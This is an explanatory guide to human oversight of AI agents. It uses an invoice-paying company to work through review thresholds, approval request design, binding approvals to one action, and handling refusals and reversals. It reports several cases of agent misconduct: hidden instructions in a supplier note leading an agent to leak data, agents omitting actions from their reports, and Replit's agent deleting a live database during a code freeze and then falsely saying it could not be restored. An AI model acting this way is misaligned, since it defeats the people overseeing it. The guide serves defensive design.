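| p | Chance that the action is harmful | 0.001 |
| h | Detection rate | 0.6 |
| L | Loss if a harmful action goes through | To be found |
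| c | Cost of one review, such as five minutes at $48 an hour | $4 |
| f | Wrongful refusal rate | 0.02 |
| D | Cost of the delay when a reviewer refuses a good action | $50 |

The right side comes to about $5. Dividing this by p × h, which is 0.0006, gives a loss of about $8,300. On average, the company saves money by reviewing only payments above that amount. If the detection rate falls to 20%, the threshold rises to about $25,000. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved, it would be about $37,000.

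With these figures, a $5 review of an $80,000 payment prevents an average loss of $48. The review would still be worth its cost if the controller caught only one bad payment in 15. Reviewing a $400 payment prevents an average loss of 24 cents. The $10,000 threshold suggested earlier for the invoice agent is harder to defend, because a review at that amount is worth its cost only if the controller catches at least half of the bad payments.

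The chance of harm affects the threshold just as much. Suppose one in 50 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent. The threshold is then a loss of about $415, so the clerk should check nearly all of them. If her phone calls catch 80% of the false accounts, fewer bad payments reach the controller. If this reduces p for the controller's review from 0.001 to 0.0002, the controller's threshold rises from $8,300 to about $42,000. A company that adds a good early check may be able to drop a later one.

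According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the best schedule for confirmations depends on how accurate the agent is and how long it takes to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo its work. The study's participants were content with fewer confirmations when the agent's accuracy was high.

The formula treats each review separately, which is misleading if extra requests reduce the reviewer's attention. Suppose the controller reviews three payments of $80,000 a day and catches 60% of the bad ones. She prevents an average loss of $144 a day, and her reviews cost $15. If the company also has her review the other 47 daily payments, at $400 each, and her detection rate drops to an assumed 20%, she prevents only about $52 a day, and her reviews cost $250.

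The formula uses averages, so a firm that could not survive losing $80,000 should review such payments even if the calculation comes out slightly against reviewing them.

### Measuring a reviewer

The company can estimate the cost of a review from wages, but it has to measure the detection rate, because asking the reviewers is not enough. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final experiment, also with 12 people, a new display helped participants find errors faster without meaningfully improving their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people with the old display. Yan's participants reported feeling similarly in control in all three groups, including the one that let the most harmful actions through.

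The override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that a reviewer rejects, has the same weakness as the 93% figure, but its trend can be more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell et al.) suggests checking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time or as its work gets more complex. Fewer rejections could mean that the reviewer has become less careful or that the agent has improved. A colleague can find out which by re-examining a sample of approved payments. If errors in the sample rise while rejections fall, the reviewer has become less careful. This works for common mistakes, such as a wrong amount, but a sample will seldom contain a rare fraud.

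A very short response time can show that a reviewer didn't check a request, since nobody can check an order, a delivery and an account number in three seconds. For longer reviews, response time is a poor guide to quality. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who had to read a full log of events took a median of 39 seconds per decision, compared with 33 seconds for people with the best display. The slower group approved more harmful requests, 33% compared with 24%, although chance could explain that difference. A stronger sign of poor review is that a reviewer spends no longer on a complicated request than on a simple one, or stops asking for further information when the stakes rise.

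Planted test cases measure detection most directly. The company could slip one forged request a week into the controller's normal work, with the software set to block the payment if she approves it. Over a year she would see about 50. If she caught 30, her true detection rate would probably be between 46% and 72%. At $4 a review, the year's test would cost about $200 of her time, plus the work of making convincing forgeries. Crude forgeries are easier to spot, so a company that can only make those will overestimate her detection rate.

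Planting forged requests also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. The controller normally gets about 15 requests a week, so adding one forgery a week raises the share of bad requests from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 16. If people find common targets more easily than rare ones, she will become more alert. This is good for the company, but the measured rate then holds only while the planting continues. The company should tell her that it runs tests, but not when, because a secret test may look like a trap and damage her trust.

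### Improving a reviewer

The remedy depends on why the reviewer misses harmful actions. For a clerk with too many requests, Mitchell and her co-authors recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks. They also suggest treating a missed test case as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. These measures would do little for a controller who gets three requests a day, because she isn't tired. Regular test cases are more promising for her, since they give her something to find.

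Rotation also has drawbacks in a small company. Few people there have the authority and independence to release an $80,000 payment, and a director who does it one week in four will know the suppliers less well than the controller does. The director might bring a fresh perspective but miss things the controller would have noticed, such as an August invoice from a supplier that never bills in August.

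Training is more likely to help if it covers particular errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed hidden defects had often checked the code, but in ways that could not have revealed the problem, so general advice to be vigilant would not have helped. The controller needs to know which frauds her company is likely to face and which check exposes each one. To catch a false bank account, for example, she should compare its number with the one on the last payment the supplier confirmed receiving.

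Software can also make that comparison every time. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, which would leave the controller with questions such as whether the price is fair or the supplier's explanation is plausible. The company should also avoid judging the controller by how many invoices she clears in a day, because that gives her a reason to approve doubtful ones, and training wouldn't remove it.

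## What the approver must see and what record must remain

A rested, well-trained controller will still approve a bad payment if nothing in the request reveals the problem. Hossain and colleagues give an example close to the invoice agent's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to email the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it would violate the user's instructions.

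In their experiment, the rate of bad approvals was 55% with an ordinary prompt. It fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact parameters, and to 33% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log of events. The rate was lowest, at 24%, with a display that contained the same facts as the log but connected them by stating what the earlier steps and the pending action would do together. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain, because the plausible range ran from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to four points more.

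### What a request should contain

A request should show the exact action and its target, the effect in plain words, whether anyone can undo it, whose instruction it carries out, what is unusual about it, and at least one fact from a source other than the agent. A bad request to change a supplier's bank details might read "Update supplier record 318?", followed by the agent's comment that the change is routine and will prevent a late payment. The clerk can't tell which supplier it concerns or that it involves a bank account. A good request for the same change could look like this.

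| Part of the request | What the clerk sees | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and target | Replace the bank account of Halden Packaging (supplier 318). The old account ends in 4417. The new number appears after your call. | A record number doesn't tell her what would change |
| Effect | All later payments to Halden go to the new account, starting with $80,000 on Thursday. | The change moves no money that day, so it can look harmless |
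| Undoing it | Easy until Thursday's payment. After that, the company may not recover the money. | She knows how much depends on getting it right |
| Whose instruction | An email that arrived on Monday at 9:12. No employee requested the change. | Anyone can send an email |
| What is unusual | Halden's first change of bank in six years. The email also gives a new phone number. | She knows where to look first |
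| Facts from another source | Halden's phone number, on file since 2021. Call it and type in the account number you hear. | The email can't confirm itself |

The software hides the new account number so that the clerk can't read it out and have a busy person agree. It shows her the number after she types in what she heard, and lets her approve only if the two match. The date beside the phone number matters because a fraudster may get the company to change the phone number first.

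IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, with useful details such as the action's risk or a confidence score. The clerk can read the middle column of the table in under a minute. The confidence score is less useful here, because an agent deceived by a good forgery may be very confident. AWS advises companies to store the full context, including the agent's reasoning and data sources, and to let the reviewer open it from the screen where she decides. The request then stays short, and a clerk who wants to look further can still see everything.

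### Facts that don't come from the agent

If the agent fills in the whole form itself, it may leave out the fact that matters most. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents had to pass through a page containing a fact that made an action harmful. In runs with a DeepSeek model, the agent received that page every time, yet 39% to 87% of runs ended in the harmful action. Agents that went ahead almost never told the user about the problem. When the fact was instead in an email that the task didn't require them to open, agents seldom opened it, but they stopped in eight of the nine runs in which they did.

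At the invoice company, that email could be a warning from Halden that someone is impersonating its staff. The agent may never open it, so the "what is unusual" line should come from software that searches the supplier's correspondence and payment history for every change of bank details.

Agents also leave most of their actions out of their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. This share was no higher in sessions that went smoothly than in those that later needed human correction. The figure probably overstates the problem, since each claim counted for at most one action and nobody needs to hear about every file an agent reads. But an approver who relies on the agent's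 summary can't tell which omissions are harmless.

A company might have a second model check the agent's claims against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this in their research and compared the model's verdicts on 99 claims with a human coder's. The model accepted 66 claims, and the coder rejected 37 of those. They had chosen the sample to cover different kinds of verdict, so 37 of 66 isn't a general error rate, but they considered the check too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

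Ordinary code is a better source than the agent for the details in an approval request. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a recorder takes the action, the file and the recipient from the calls the agent makes, and never uses the agent's description of them. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor behind the display flagged 107 of 120 violations, but missed seven and found the evidence incomplete for six. When the researchers withheld part of the event record, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. A request should therefore state what is missing, for example "no delivery record found", because an approver could take a blank line to mean that nothing is wrong.

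### A backup that was not read-only

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation when it proposes a complex command. In the example IMDA gives, the command copies a whole database, compresses the copy and saves it in a backup folder with the day's date in the filename. According to the explanation, CodeBuddy will make a full backup and won't modify the original database, so this is "a read-only operation".

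This is much easier to understand than the command, and it is right about the database. But the operation isn't read-only, because it writes a file. That file contains the whole database, so anyone who can open the backup folder can now read it all. The file's name includes the date but not the time, so a second backup on the same day replaces the first. If a developer made a backup in the morning and damaged the database at noon, running the command in the afternoon would overwrite the good copy with a damaged one.

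The explanation mentions the new file, and a careful developer could work out the rest, but the label "read-only" discourages her from trying. CodeBuddy lets the agent read files without approval, so the label also suggests that the command belongs in the safest class.

Showing the exact command beside the explanation helps a developer who can read it, but the command may not reveal its effect either. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A more reliable method is to run the command on a disposable copy of the files and list the files it created, changed or deleted. For the backup, the list would have one entry, a new or overwritten file in the backup folder, which would show that the command was not read-only.

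### Whether explanations improve judgement

Even an accurate explanation may make people more willing to approve without helping them decide better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people in the United States each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI model. The researchers had prepared the model's answers in advance. Half were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

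| What came with the answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants rejected 22% of wrong answers without an explanation and 17% of those with one. Sources worked better, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. Participants accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

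*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder result. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also raised confidence without improving accuracy. These studies suggest that an agent's argument for its own action is more likely to speed up approval than to improve it.

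None of these people were approving payments, and the sources in the study by Kim and colleagues were mostly accurate, unlike a forged email. If the request linked to that email as its source, it might seem better supported without containing any more evidence. Some of Kim's participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. This is a reason to make the clerk type in the number she heard on the phone, since she can't do that without making the call.

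Contradictions also help people notice errors. Some of the wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves, and participants accepted 70% of the answers that came with them, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Software can look for such conflicts and put them at the top of the request, for example "invoice for 400 units, delivery record for 40". The agent's reasoning can stay available behind a link, labeled as the agent's.

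### Tying an approval to one action

A good request protects the company only if the software carries out the action that the approver saw. If the controller approves an $80,000 payment to Halden on Tuesday and the agent revises it on Wednesday, her approval must not cover the revised version.

The software can ensure this with a hash, a short code computed from data, which changes if any of the data changes. When the controller approves, the software computes a hash from the supplier, amount, account and date, and stores it with her decision. Just before paying, it computes the hash again from the payment it is about to make. If the two hashes differ, it holds the payment and requests a new approval.

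The hash has to cover both the parameters and what they refer to. A payment call may contain only "supplier 318" and "$80,000", and the software looks up the account when it pays. If someone changes Halden's account between approval and payment, the call is identical but the money goes to a different account. Approving a script by its name has the same problem, because someone can edit the script after it is approved.

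*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, makes each approval valid for a single call. Its software rejects the call if any argument differs from what the reviewer approved. The call uses up the approval even if the tool fails. A payment that returns an error has sometimes gone through, so a reusable approval would let the agent pay $80,000 twice. Someone should check the bank account before approving another attempt. *Agenra* proves that its design enforces these rules, but the proof covers only calls that pass through its software. An agent with a second route to the bank could bypass the rules.

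An approval should also expire. The controller based the decision on the facts as of Tuesday, and by the following month Halden may have issued a refund or gone bankrupt. Expiry at the end of the payment date would suit most invoices.

The software has to verify who is approving. If a reply to an email counts as approval, anyone who gets into the controller's mailbox can release $80,000. She should approve in an application that checks her identity when she decides, preferably with a second factor such as a security key. The application should also check that she is still the controller, since she may have changed jobs after the request was created.

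These rules would be tiresome for small, frequent actions, and AWS allows standing approvals for routine ones. It recommends that each approval be auditable, revocable and limited to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. It advises against approving all future actions of one type, because that effectively removes human oversight of those actions.

### Confirming a call or taking it over

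Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, offers two ways to get a user's approval, which differ in who carries out the action. With simple confirmation, the application receives the proposed function, its parameters and a unique identifier for that call, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. The user can only confirm or deny the call. If she confirms, the agent makes it.

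With "return of control", the agent prepares the call and hands it to the application. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates this with an employee who requests three days of leave. The application shows a form with the number of days and the start date. The employee notices that the leave begins on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form. The application, rather than the agent, then files the request.

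The final check has to come after the last edit, because the agent has checked only the original request. In AWS's example, the employee has five days of leave left, and the agent confirms that three are available. If he then changes the request from three days to 100, only the leave system can stop him.

For the invoice company, simple confirmation suits the change of bank details, since the clerk should reject a wrong account number rather than edit it. Return of control would suit a payment in which the model misread $8,000 as $80,000. But a controller who rewrites a payment and then releases it has both started and authorised it, which breaks the separation of duties. The application could let her lower the amount alone but require a second person to approve any increase or change of payee. Return of control also takes more work to build, because the company has to write the form and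 the code that makes the payment.

### Signed authorisations

An approval stored in one company's database is of little use to a bank or a supplier, who can't tell whether someone altered it. A digital signature is a code that the signer's device computes from the approval with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the approval hasn't changed since it was signed.

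The human resources director issues Terminal 3's payroll credential before each run. In outline, the agent never handles salaries or account numbers, only meaningless reference codes, so a hidden instruction can't make it leak that data. The secure hardware that enforces the credential records every step, including blocked ones, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The credential authorises payments up to a total, which the director approves without seeing the individual payments. If salaries come to $900,000 and she adds a 3% margin, up to $27,000 in wrong payments could fit under the limit.

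Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to authorise purchases by agents. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of signed authorisation, called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. A hash links both mandates to the same basket.

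If the budget holder is present, she sees the final basket, say 20 chairs for $3,100, and signs for exactly that. If she won't be there, she can sign an "open" mandate in advance that sets limits, such as 20 chairs for at most $3,500. The mandate names the agent's key, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. The agent later signs the final basket, and the merchant's software checks it against her limits. The agent may not reuse the mandate for another basket unless the merchant has rejected the previous one.

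AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so the screen where the user gives consent must run on ordinary code, without a language model. Otherwise, a deceived agent could show the user one basket and have them sign for another.

A signature proves that someone consented, but not that she understood. According to the specification, verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user saw. At most, they can show what the screen displayed. A clerk who approves sixty requests without reading them still produces sixty valid signatures, and someone else may have used her unlocked computer. With an open mandate, the budget holder hasn't seen the basket at all, so the agent could buy 20 of the wrong chairs without exceeding her limits.

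### The record of a decision

The company needs a record that lets someone else work out later what the approver knew and why she decided as she did. *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026), a design for agents that work with maps and other spatial data, requires every released decision to be reconstructable from the parameters, software versions, evidence and human decisions, without relying on the model's hidden reasoning. Papantoniou and Hilton have only walked through an invented case, so the design is untested, but the principle is sound for payments too. The record for Halden's bank details might look like this.

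| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and role | The clerk's name; accounts clerk; logged in with a security key |
| Time | Request sent Monday 9:20, opened 10:05, decided 10:31 |
| Evidence shown | Saved copy of the request, plus the account number she typed in |
| Decision | Rejected |
| Reason | Halden has not changed banks |
| Outcome | Old account kept; Halden confirmed on Friday that Thursday's $80,000 had arrived |

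The evidence field must hold a copy of what the approver saw rather than a link to Halden's record, because the record may change later. The software must write these entries itself, in a log that neither the agent nor the approver can edit.

AWS's list of what to log includes the reviewer's rationale and any escalation, but not the outcome. Without the outcome, the company knows how often the clerk approves but not how often she is right. Somebody has to add the outcome days or weeks later, so companies probably leave that field empty more often than any other. The company can partly automate this, for example by marking a payment as confirmed when it appears on the supplier's next statement.

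The reason can be brief. "Phoned Halden, number matches" is enough for an approval. People tend to choose the first item in a list of standard reasons, so a short free-text field is better for the few decisions that matter.

### Surveillance of staff

The same record also contains detailed information about how approvers work. IMDA recommends tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, and using data analytics to find "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ significantly from the norm. Very short response times can be a sign of inattention, and an unusual pattern could point to someone who approves payments for a friend. But an outlier may also be the only person doing the job properly. If nine reviewers approve 99% of requests and a tenth approves 94%, the tenth may be catching problems the others miss. This kind of comparison doesn't work in a firm with one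 clerk and one controller, because there are too few people to establish a norm.

An unusual pattern in someone's approvals or rejections is a reason to re-examine a sample of those decisions before questioning the person. A clerk who thinks managers count her rejections may approve doubtful requests, and one who expects blame for every bad approval may refuse good ones. Either reaction would lead to worse decisions and a less useful record.

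The company can get most of the benefit with limited monitoring. It needs the six fields, but not recordings of the clerk's screen or keystrokes. It can restrict individual records to people who investigate incidents or audit payments, give managers only totals, and delete the records after a set period. It should tell staff all this before monitoring begins.

A good record can also protect staff. If the controller releases $80,000 to a false account and the saved request didn't mention that the account was new, the record shows that the fault lay in the request. A log with only her name, the time and the word "approved" would make her alone appear to be at fault. She should be able to see her own records and add a correction if, for example, the software logged a reason she didn't give.

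## What happens when approval is refused, late or disputed

The company should decide in advance what happens when the finance controller is on a plane and can't answer a request, when she rejects a payment and the budget holder objects, or when somebody discovers on Friday that Thursday's approval was a mistake. The people involved will be in a hurry and may disagree.

### One payment in seven states

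Suppose that at 9:00 on Tuesday the agent requests approval to pay Halden Packaging $80,000 on Thursday. Most such payments are approved and paid, but the request can also end up in several other states. The company could set these rules for each state.

| State | Time limit | Deputy | Default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending: the controller has to decide | Tuesday 17:00 | A director with no stake in the purchase | The request escalates and the software keeps holding the payment |
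| Escalated: the director has to decide | Thursday noon | A second director | The request expires |
| Approved: the software will pay on Thursday | End of Thursday | The director can withdraw the approval if the controller is away | The software pays, and an unused approval lapses |
| Rejected: the software blocks the payment | One working day to answer an objection | A second director, if the first made the decision | The refusal stands |
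| Expired: nobody decided in time | One working day to tell Halden and make a new request | The accounts clerk, if the employee who set the task is away | The software pays nothing |
| Stopped: someone has suspended the agent | Four working hours to review the reason | A director, if the controller is away or stopped the agent herself | The agent stays off and people pay urgent invoices by hand |
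| Reversed: the company is recovering money already sent | One hour from discovery to call the bank | Anyone in accounts | The software blocks further payments to that account |

These limits suit an invoice due in two days, but one due today would need shorter limits. The approved state is the only one in which the money is paid if nobody acts, so the clerk and the budget holder have from Tuesday's approval until Thursday's payment to object.

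Keeping the states separate also makes the record more useful. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that checks agents' actions against a company's policies. It has four outcomes: executed, blocked, pending approval and failed, which means that a mandatory step, such as writing the audit log, could not be completed. If a company recorded both refused and expired requests as "blocked", it could not tell whether a controller had reviewed and refused them or had been too busy to answer.

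### When nobody answers

Deny by default means that an action does not run without a valid approval. The design by Raghav and colleagues applies this rule to any action that matches no policy. If no one answers in time, the software either cancels the action or keeps holding it, depending on the company's settings.

Whether the software holds or terminates an unanswered request matters if the controller returns on Monday and approves last Thursday's payment. If the software is still holding the request, her approval may release money based on outdated facts. If the software has terminated it, the agent has to make a new request, which will show whether Halden has since been paid some other way. Termination is therefore better for payments, but holding may suit a long computing job that would be expensive to restart.

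*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that can respond to an agent's action in six ways. One response, "escalate", sends the decision to a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow, and makes the original agent wait for the answer. The definition includes no deadline, so if the software escalated Halden's payment to a director who had left the company, the money would be safe but the request could wait indefinitely.

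Two of Tallam's other responses do take time limits. "Defer" waits for a condition, such as a completed security check, and if the deadline passes, the software evaluates the action again and may escalate it. Tallam defines "pause" so that the agent resumes when any time limit runs out. A company should not use a timed pause to wait for the controller, because the payment could continue if she doesn't respond, although later checks might still catch a bad payment.

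Both designs are proposals, and neither has been shown to handle late approvals successfully in practice. Raghav and colleagues, of the company SuperAgentX AI, report that their software made the expected decision in all nine cases of a basic test, but they leave studying the effectiveness of human approval to future work. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, not the whole system with live agents.

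When approval of a payment is late, the better default depends on whether fraud or delay would cost the company more on average. If one in 1,000 payments of $80,000 is fraudulent, releasing one without review costs $80 on average. If a day's delay costs $50, denying the payment by default is only slightly better, and if the delay costs $500, releasing the payment looks better.

This calculation holds only if unanswered requests are as safe as the others. A fraudster who learned that unanswered requests are paid would send a forged invoice on the first day of the controller's holiday. If that raised the share of fraudulent payments among unanswered requests to one in 50, the average loss would be $1,600. Appointing a deputy, so that fewer requests go unanswered, is safer than changing the default.

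### When waiting does harm

Deny by default works for invoices because paying an invoice a day late rarely causes serious harm. It can fail in air traffic control because aircraft, as Gaube and colleagues put it, "cannot be parked or paused". Suppose an AI system predicts a collision and recommends that one aircraft turn. If the software blocks the recommendation because the controller has not answered, both aircraft stay on course for the collision.

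Allowing every recommendation by default would not be safe either, because the system can resolve one conflict and create another. In the case Gaube and colleagues describe, controllers can change a recommendation, check it with a pilot or a supervisor, or switch off part of the system and return to manual procedures. If the systems become unusable, many organisations have basic backups with just enough functionality to land all aircraft safely as soon as possible.

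Automated insulin delivery, another of their cases, has a similar problem because the device adjusts a diabetic person's insulin while they sleep. If each adjustment needed approval and lapsed without it, the person could be dangerously ill by morning. They can switch to manual control only while awake.

The exception to deny by default should therefore be narrow. A company can authorise a particular action in advance if nobody could answer in time and waiting would probably do more harm than a mistaken action. Raghav and colleagues give the example of a liquefied natural gas terminal. If sensors detect a leak and the software has validated the reading, an agent may sound the alarm and stop the gas transfer without asking anyone. Without the validation, one faulty sensor could shut down the terminal.

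In their banking example, an agent may place a temporary hold on a high-risk transaction, but a fraud officer must approve a permanent block on the account. The invoice company could likewise let its agent freeze payments to Halden after a report of fraud. It should not let the agent pay Halden just because an email calls the invoice urgent. If a late payment really would cut off the electricity, the company needs a deputy who can decide that day.

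### What a refusal covers

An approval should cover one exact payment, but a refusal has to cover other attempts to make the same payment too. If a controller rejected an $80,000 payment and the rejection applied only to that exact call, the agent could propose $79,999 a minute later, or two payments of $40,000. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after repeated blocks, which limits how often the agent can try, but a disguised second attempt might still succeed.

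A refusal can also block too much, so its scope should depend on why the controller refused. If she rejects an $80,000 payment because the agent misread an invoice for $8,000, the software should still let the correct payment go ahead.

| Reason for refusing | What the software should block | When the block ends |
|---|---|---|
| The bank account is false | Every payment to that account, under any supplier's name | Only if a new investigation shows that the account is genuine |
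| The amount is wrong | Payments on that invoice totalling more than $8,000 | When Halden issues a corrected invoice |
| The goods have not arrived | Every payment for that order | When the warehouse records the delivery |
| The request lacks information | That payment, including in smaller parts | When the controller has seen the information and approved |

A short list of reasons beside the "reject" button, with a text field for anything unusual, would let the software set the scope of the rejection. The agent should receive the reason too. Otherwise it may keep changing a payment's amount when the problem is the account.

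The refusal also has to apply to other agents working on the same task. In Tallam's design, an agent can pass on only permissions it holds, and every permission expires, but a later refusal doesn't automatically apply to an agent that already has permission. Suppose a coordinating agent gives a payment agent permission at 9:00 to pay Halden until 17:00, and the controller rejects the payment at 10:00. Tallam's software checks the payment agent's permission against what the coordinator held at 9:00, so removing the coordinator's permission at 10:00 would not stop the payment. The software would have to restrict the payment agent separately.

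Agents can also pass on work without a formal handover. Raghav and colleagues count any resource that one agent can write to and another can read, including a shared folder, as a communication channel. After the controller rejects Halden's invoice, an agent might leave it in such a folder marked "unpaid", and another agent might pick it up with no sign of the rejection.

The most reliable place to enforce a refusal is the payment tool. Before each payment, the tool can check the account, the invoice and the order against a list of refusals, whichever agent requests it. Any other payment tool the company has must use the same list.

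### Why more people can stop than permit

Giving more people the power to stop a payment makes a bad one less likely to go out, while giving more people the power to approve it alone makes that more likely. Suppose five people see each large payment, and each recognises a bad one 60% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop it, a bad payment goes out only when all five miss it, about 1% of the time. If any one of them can approve it, a bad payment goes out when at least one misses it, about 92% of the time.

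Letting all five people stop payments causes more false alarms. If each person wrongly suspects 2% of good payments, the five together will stop about 10%. At three large payments a day, they will stop a good one every three or four days, which the company can tolerate if someone reviews it promptly. Colleagues influence one another, so the difference between the two arrangements would be smaller than this.

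Industry has long made a similar division between the authority to stop work and the authority to restart it. US offshore oil and gas regulations require operators to let everyone on a facility stop work when there is imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over. At Raghav and colleagues' gas terminal, the agent can likewise stop the transfer, but a control room supervisor must approve the restart.

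The clerk at the invoice company also needs protection from reprisal, especially when stopping a payment the controller has approved. The company should also define what a stop does to work in progress. If the clerk suspends the agent after it has sent 17 of 40 payments, the software has to record which 17, so that nobody sends them again by hand.

### Overturning a refusal

Suppose the controller rejects Halden's invoice because the warehouse has no record of the delivery. The budget holder says the goods arrived yesterday, and Halden threatens to withhold the next shipment. The budget holder may well be right, but she has a stake in the purchase and can only reject payments, not approve them.

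A director who has no stake in the purchase and did not make the original decision is better placed to settle the dispute. The director should be senior because the whole company bears the loss if the decision is wrong, but seniority isn't enough. A managing director who promised Halden prompt payment has the same motive as the budget holder. The director should see the controller's reason and ask what has changed. A signed delivery note would be new evidence, unlike a second angry email from Halden.

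Some refusals should not be open to this kind of appeal. If the clerk rejected a new bank account because Halden said it had not changed banks, a director's judgment cannot make the account genuine. Only another check with Halden, through a known contact, could justify a different decision.

The software can also overturn a refusal without an appeal. In the design by Raghav and colleagues, a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it if both have the same priority, but an "allow" rule with a higher priority overrides the denial. Anyone who can set priorities can therefore permit what a colleague has refused, so the company should require two people to change them, as it does for raising the agent's payment limit.

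### Emergency access with later review

Hospitals sometimes let one person permit an action and have others review it afterwards. A doctor outside a patient's usual care team may find the patient's record locked. In an emergency, many systems let the doctor "break the glass", which means opening the record after giving a reason. The system logs the access for later review. Computing departments similarly keep emergency administrator accounts, for example to regain control when the normal login system fails.

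Emergency access with later review makes sense when a patient could die while the doctor waits for permission. However, it removes a protection, and the review can discourage misuse but can't prevent the first instance. Stop-work authority doesn't require an emergency, because a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay.

Emergency access can also become routine. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital's record system for a 2006 paper, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*. They found that staff routinely used exceptions to the normal access rules. The logs were too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

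Emergency access suits payments less well, because a review the next morning may come too late to recover the money. The invoice company could still let one director release up to $10,000 in an emergency, as long as the money goes to an account the company has paid before and another director reviews the payment the next working day. If this happens more than a few times a year, the company probably needs better deputies. The agent should never have emergency access, because a forged email could lead it to use that access when there is no emergency.

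### Reversing what has already happened

A company can cancel a payment internally until the software sends it, but afterwards can only try to compensate for it. Tallam's "rollback" returns an agent to an earlier saved state and runs a compensating action, where one exists, for each step the agent has taken. For a wrong invoice match, the compensating action is to restore the old record. A sent email has no compensating action, so Tallam wants companies to identify actions that cannot be compensated and explicitly authorise them beforehand.

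An $80,000 payment falls in between. The company can ask its bank to recall the money, but the payment isn't reversed until the money comes back. Until then, the software should show "recall requested" and the amount recovered so far. If it showed "reversed" too early, the company might pay the real Halden from money it no longer has.

A compensating action can also do damage. In Tallam's design, a policy that authorises an action under some condition also authorises the compensation if the condition later fails. This is reasonable for undoing an invoice match, but an agent deceived about which payment was fraudulent could recall the genuine one. A person should therefore confirm the details before the company contacts the bank. Anyone in accounts may make the call, because a few minutes can matter and a mistaken recall is usually easier to repair than a lost payment.

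### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming service Replit. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

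Lemkin had refused in advance, but only by instructing the model. He complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. The software did not hold the deletion for his approval, so he had no chance to reject it.

Replit's engineers were best placed to prevent the loss, because they could have kept the agent away from live data before Lemkin started. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

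After the deletion, Lemkin was the person who could act, and the agent's false report might have led him to give up. Instructions for undoing an action should therefore come from the software or from a person who knows the system. At the invoice company, the payment record could show the phone number of the bank's fraud department, so the clerk doesn't have to ask the agent whether the payment can be recalled.

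### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. That was 12 weeks after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

Before 18 June, the staff who set the agent's permissions could have restricted it to the sites its task required, and the people who ran the Medicare system could have tested whether outsiders could reach the files. On 18 June, a person at OpenAI could have refused the access only if the software had held it for approval, and could have interrupted it only if an alert had reached them in time.

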